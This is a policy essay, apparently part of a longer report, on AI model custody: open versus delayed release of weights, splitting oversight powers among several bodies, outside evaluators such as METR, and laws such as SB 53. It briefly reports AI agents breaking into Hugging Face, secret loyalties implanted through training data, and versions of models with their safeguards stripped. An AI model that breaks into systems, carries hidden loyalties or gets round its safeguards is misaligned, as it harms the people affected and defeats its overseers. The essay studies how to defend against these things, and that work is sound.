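Once a dangerous model's weights are released, copies remain in circulation, but people can make them less dangerous by repairing software, screening DNA orders and stockpiling vaccines. Courts, newspapers and elections would still be there to help. An entrenched tyrant can disable those institutions. However, a tyrant's rule can end through death or defeat in war, while deaths from a pandemic can't be reversed.

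Staying closed may not even preserve the option of publishing later, because a captured custodian would have every reason not to use it.

A simple calculation makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose that keeping models closed reduces the chance of a catastrophe from misuse by *a* and raises the chance of an entrenched tyranny by *b*, over the same period. If the catastrophe would do harm *H* and the tyranny would be *k* times as bad, closed custody is better when

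a × H > b × k × H

or, more simply, when b < a / k.

If closed custody cuts the risk of misuse by one percentage point and tyranny is three times as bad as misuse, closed custody is better as long as it raises the risk of tyranny by less than a third of a point. It would still be better if that risk rose from 5% to 5.3%, but not if it rose to 5.4%.

The best available figures for misuse are forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts about the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, then fell to 0.4% if governments and companies combined closed weights, safeguards against jailbreaks, and screening of DNA orders and customers.

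The whole package was therefore worth 0.85 points a year in that scenario. The experts didn't say how much of this came from closing the weights, and governments can require DNA screening whether models are open or closed. If closed weights accounted for half, *a* would be 0.425 points. With tyranny still three times as bad, the break-even would then be about 0.14 points a year.

The experts also misjudged the timing. Most expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

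The value of *k* is partly a moral judgement. Someone comparing an epidemic that kills 100,000 people with decades of dictatorship over a large country might set it far above three, while a person who fears a pandemic that kills billions might set it below one.

Nobody can measure *b* yet, because there has never been an AI-enabled tyranny to study. *b* is also easy to overestimate, since it covers only the tyrannies that open weights would have prevented. In the invented model with several custodians, a single custodian had a 7.9% chance of capture. If every capture led to tyranny, open weights would have to prevent only about 4% of those tyrannies to make up a third of a percentage point. But most captures would fall well short of tyranny, and open weights help least against the worst captures. Open weights also help aspiring tyrants, so *b* might be negative, and closed custody would then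 be better on both counts.

Both *a* and *b* also shrink if anyone can already download a similar model.

### Publishing after a delay

Delayed release is meant to combine some of the benefits of closed and open models. The developer first gives defenders access to a closed model and publishes the weights later. AISI already treats the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders to prepare, and a planned delay would make that time more predictable.

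In July 2025, OpenAI briefly postponed the release of gpt-oss to run more safety tests. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, users have since made hundreds of versions without its safeguards.

Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights, but this did not make the model harmless. Firefox's developers publish fixes to its code before the updated browser reaches users. On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Even a few months' notice is useful to software makers, who can respond by sending out updates faster, but it would do much less to prepare hospitals for a new virus.

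Testing during the delay is often inadequate too. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of its proposed evaluation standards, and most met none.

How long to delay release depends on the danger. Each extra month gives defenders more time but leaves the public further behind the custodian. Six months might be enough to patch a lot of software, and a six-month-old model could still be a useful alternative to the official one. A model that could help someone make a pandemic virus might have to stay closed for years, and by then it would be a poor check on the custodian. Delayed release is therefore a better compromise for hacking risks than for biological ones.

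Whether delayed publication protects against a captured custodian also depends on who can extend the delay. A captured custodian could keep postponing publication by calling for more tests. A fixed publication date would prevent this, but it would also force an honest custodian to publish a model that had turned out to be dangerous. To avoid both problems, an independent body would have to decide when the delay ends and hold its own copy of the weights in case the custodian refused to publish.

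## Dividing the powers of custody among several bodies

A body that could decide when a company must publish its weights might also be able to halt a training run, and an executive might need its consent to use a model without safeguards. This arrangement is the best reply that supporters of closed custody have to the fear of capture, because it gives some of the custodian's powers to other people while keeping the model closed, so that no terrorist can download it.

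### Who could hold each power

To monitor a company's internal use of its model, outsiders would have to read its complete logs, including those of the chief executive's use. The safest way to get them is for the company's machines to copy every entry immediately to storage that the company can't edit. A small team would have to rely on AI to search so many records, preferably another company's model. The team would also need the right to report what it found to someone able to act on it.

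The company could need a second party's consent to make updates. Engineers could build the servers to load only weights, instructions and filters that the second party has signed with a cryptographic key. Fingerprints of the weights would then help prevent secret changes as well as reveal them.

Dividing these powers could slow a company's response, and it may have to fix a jailbreak within a day. The rules could let the company tighten a safeguard at once and explain afterwards, but require a second party's consent before it loosens one. A company can also misuse a tighter safeguard, as the plan to make Fable 5 secretly less useful to some researchers showed, so the second party would have to review those changes soon after they took effect.

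A second party's consent offers little protection if that party can't tell what it is approving. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend audits for secret loyalties that cover the model, its training data and its training code. The data might include examples that taught the loyalty, and the code might contain an undocumented training step. They also want several independent groups to try to make each model break its written rules. Those rules should tell models that do AI research to refuse to insert a secret loyalty or help anyone get round security. The auditors would need skills close to the company's own, and proof that the model they examined was the one the company was running.

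Limits on use raise two problems. An executive may want a model without safeguards, so unlocking one could require two keys, with a second party holding one of them. The custodian's opponents may also have no comparable capabilities. Davidson and colleagues want companies to share capabilities with several independent institutions, and governments to build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive branch.

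A legislative committee with its own access to a leading model could use it to look for loopholes in an emergency-powers bill before the president's lawyers exploit them. The committee would need staff who understood the answers, a private copy of the model or a service whose logs the company couldn't read, and a guarantee that nobody could slow the service down during a crisis.

A court or regulator could hold the power to withdraw a model, but it would have to learn of the danger, order the withdrawal quickly, and be able to enforce the order. OpenAI's halt system could carry out a regulator's order as fast as an employee's, but only on the machines it covers. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. But the Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security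 purposes, the systems a captured government would most want to keep.

### How many bodies should have to agree

Requiring more signatures makes misuse harder, but it also makes it easier for one captured body to obstruct the others. Suppose three bodies decide whether anyone may use a model without safeguards. Under the invented probabilities used earlier to compare one custodian with several, each body has a 5% chance of being captured separately, and there is a 3% chance that a common cause captures all three.

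If any two of the three bodies can give permission, misuse requires at least two to be captured. Without the common cause, the chance of that is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. Adding the common cause raises it to 3.7%.

| Who must agree | Captured bodies can unlock the model | Captured bodies can block honest use |
|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Any two of three | 3.7% | 3.7% |
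| All three | 3.0% | 16.8% |

Requiring all three bodies to agree hardly reduces misuse further, but it makes obstruction much more likely. That matters if, say, security staff urgently need the unrestricted model to find a flaw in a hospital's software.

Halting a model is different because a short halt usually does less damage than a coup. A law could let any one of the three bodies stop a job for a few days and require a second body to agree before the halt is extended. Under any rule, the 3% remains unless the bodies answer to different authorities, because three committees whose members all owe their jobs to the same chief executive are effectively one body.

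### What outside evaluators have seen

Some companies have begun to let outsiders examine their internal records. METR, a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. In early 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR could state that the companies had removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

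METR's next study of Anthropic was more thorough, but the public saw less of the evidence. A small team spent 11 weeks between August and October investigating whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on staffing, computing and the performance of unreleased models. It did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

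The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that without the internal data, someone looking at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. This matters for capture because rivals can't restrain a company that has pulled far ahead, and outsiders may not know that it has.

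Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment explains that the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

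Anthropic's reason is believable, since details of how it trains its models would help competitors, some of which may be less careful. But a captured company could give the same reason for removing evidence of its capture. METR's right to announce the redactions is valuable because a company that used them to hide something would at least attract attention. It would be safer for someone with legal authority to read the full version. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would achieve this if Congress were willing and the company complied.

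METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic, its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not to what it had observed in current ones. Outsiders can't tell how much METR's work influenced the decision.

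### Evaluators with desks in the building

METR did most of that work before it gained closer access. In September 2026, Amodei had proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every leading company give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. He committed Anthropic to doing this whatever its competitors did.

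The arrangement began the following month. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto publication of their conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

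Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, for three reasons. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and a financial auditor with such ties might have to withdraw from the audit. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time.

METR replies to part of this on its website, saying it accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use a significant quantity of free tokens from the companies. Gyges objects that these are worth a lot of money, even if METR would never resell them.

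METR has disputed Anthropic's risk report, which is some evidence that friendship has not silenced it. But disagreeing about the pace of research is much easier than accusing the chief executive of plotting against the public. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would let METR keep its desks after such an accusation, and six people could easily miss the evidence of a plot.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that evaluators can stay independent without government backing. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the law requires those supervisors to be there and that banks fear heavy fines. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk to end up applying for the engineers' jobs. He finds a closer comparison in Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron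 collapsed in 2001.

A law could make evaluators' access permanent and set their pay, perhaps funding it with a levy that a public body collects from AI companies. It could also bar evaluators from joining a company they had recently examined. That restriction would make recruitment harder, because few people have the necessary skills.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out, but gave no further details.

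The researchers give a different account. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face that July. Korbak said he was told he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. He believes OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also warned that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

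Both accounts could be partly right, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing valuable safety work. Outsiders can't judge without seeing the messages and the policies. Even if OpenAI's account is right, the company under investigation decided what its staff could tell the investigators and whether they had gone too far. An engineer who had evidence against the chief executive would have to guess how much it was safe to disclose. Evaluators could reduce this risk by making a written agreement with the company beforehand about what employees may tell them, and by letting an outside arbitrator settle any alleged breach.

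### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, came into force in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of their models. These developers assess the risks from internal use themselves, and must regularly send a summary of any assessment to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

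SB 53 covers only part of the danger from a captured custodian. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. A chief executive's use of a model to plan a campaign of blackmail against legislators might fall outside this definition. The Act also explicitly excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

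The Act also forbids developers to punish employees who manage serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the Act, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It doesn't mention private evaluators, so it wouldn't protect an employee who took the same evidence only to METR. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and share those reports with their directors and officers every quarter. They don't have to share a report with a director or officer accused in it, a small provision that directly addresses threats from a company's own leaders.

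New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act extends existing EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. None of these laws puts an outsider in permanent control of a company's internal logs or requires a second party's consent before an executive uses an unrestricted model.

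### Amodei's proposals for legislation

In June 2026 Amodei asked Congress to require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The framework he proposed at the time also asks developers to guard against threats from inside the company, which goes further than Anthropic's own security standard.

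*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out five principles for a federal law: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

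Anthropic has taken some smaller steps voluntarily. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve its alignment work. A future chief executive could drop either practice without asking anyone, but would have to follow a law.

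Amodei offers these rules mainly as protection against misuse and loss of control, but some would also restrain a captured company. Embedded evaluators might notice a secret project. A mandatory waiting period would give them time to examine a new model for secret loyalties before it could pass them on by helping to train its successor.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". The charge is partly fair, because a company worth a trillion dollars can easily provide desks for evaluators and pay for audits, while a small competitor might not be able to. But a speed limit would most restrict the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Amodei taking two positions that a company seeking only protection from competitors would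 be unlikely to take: that states should mostly be free to pass stricter rules, and that obeying the law should not shield a company from being sued for carelessness.

Karpf had criticised the September essay on different grounds. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but thinks the AI industry should not design its own limits, because companies will revise their proposals when they get in the way of profits. He would rather see existing agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the law more aggressively. The November outline partly addresses this concern, since Congress could make the evaluators compulsory, but it doesn't resolve his worry about who chooses them or who writes the tests. Mowshowitz supports the proposals on liability and state laws, but considers even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate", so a law that copied them would set too low a standard.

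### Whether a government veto moves the problem

A government that can only block training can't use the company's model, change the model's answers or read users' chats. This makes a veto over training much less dangerous than government ownership, though it still gives officials something to bargain with.

Suppose a company needs approval for its next training run, and an official hints that approval will come sooner if the company's chatbot stops discussing a scandal. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that could lose its lead by refusing would be under heavy pressure to comply, and the public would see only a routine approval.

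Officials could also use a veto to block every company except a friendly one, or they could exempt the army's models, which would give the government exclusive access to the most capable AI. The US government's disputes with Anthropic earlier in 2026 make such abuses easier to imagine. If the president alone controlled the veto, the single point of failure would therefore mostly move from the company to the White House.

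A better-designed veto could reduce the danger. An agency could make the decision and publish its reasons, with a right of rapid appeal to a court. The same rules could apply to the government's own models. The agency's leaders would need protection from dismissal, but that protection may not hold. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission despite a law that allows dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct.

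Amodei wants to leave states free to go further, which would help because California's attorney general could investigate a company that federal officials preferred to leave alone. Governments also need limits on their own use of AI. Davidson and colleagues propose that government AI should not serve partisan interests, and that no single person should command enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

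### Checks that a leader can remove

Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards while seizing power, but they still expect the safeguards to reduce the risk substantially. Some safeguards, such as government oversight of a company or contract terms that the technology itself enforces, are beyond any one leader's power to remove. Others become harder to remove once they work efficiently and people understand why they exist. A leader who never sees a clear opportunity to seize power may never think of doing so. Because today's leaders can't be sure who will control the best AI later, even they have reason to support limits now.

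The strength of this argument depends on the safeguard. A chief executive can end a voluntary waiting period with one email, or send METR's staff home. It is much harder for a chief executive to close a state investigation or sign an update with a key that someone else holds. A president could put pressure on all of these safeguards, though probably not quickly or quietly.

Even if a custodian can remove a check, doing so can alert others. If a company expels its evaluators the week after they ask for the chief executive's logs, employees, rivals and legislators will want to know why. The warning only helps if people can act on it, so it is most useful while soldiers, officials and engineers can still refuse to cooperate, and of little use once AI has replaced them.

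The table below sets each power against each threat. The last column covers only a company's leaders or a state that controls them, because the company's own checks may still catch a lone insider. "Someone else" must mean a person or body that neither those leaders nor that state can command.

| Power | Outside user | Powerful customer | The custodian itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Works, though often after the first harm | Works if the custodian resists pressure and can still see the logs | Works only if someone else holds it, such as outside readers with complete logs |
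| Update | Works for all users of the service at once | Works if the custodian resists pressure and runs the model on its own machines | Works only if someone else holds it, such as a second party that must sign each change |
| Limit | Works, mainly against bulk use | Works if the custodian resists pressure to grant special terms | Works only if someone else holds it, such as a second party that must approve unrestricted use |
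| Withdraw | Works, but only on future answers | Works if the custodian resists pressure and the customer has no copy of its own | Works only if someone else holds it, such as a court or regulator able to stop the machines |
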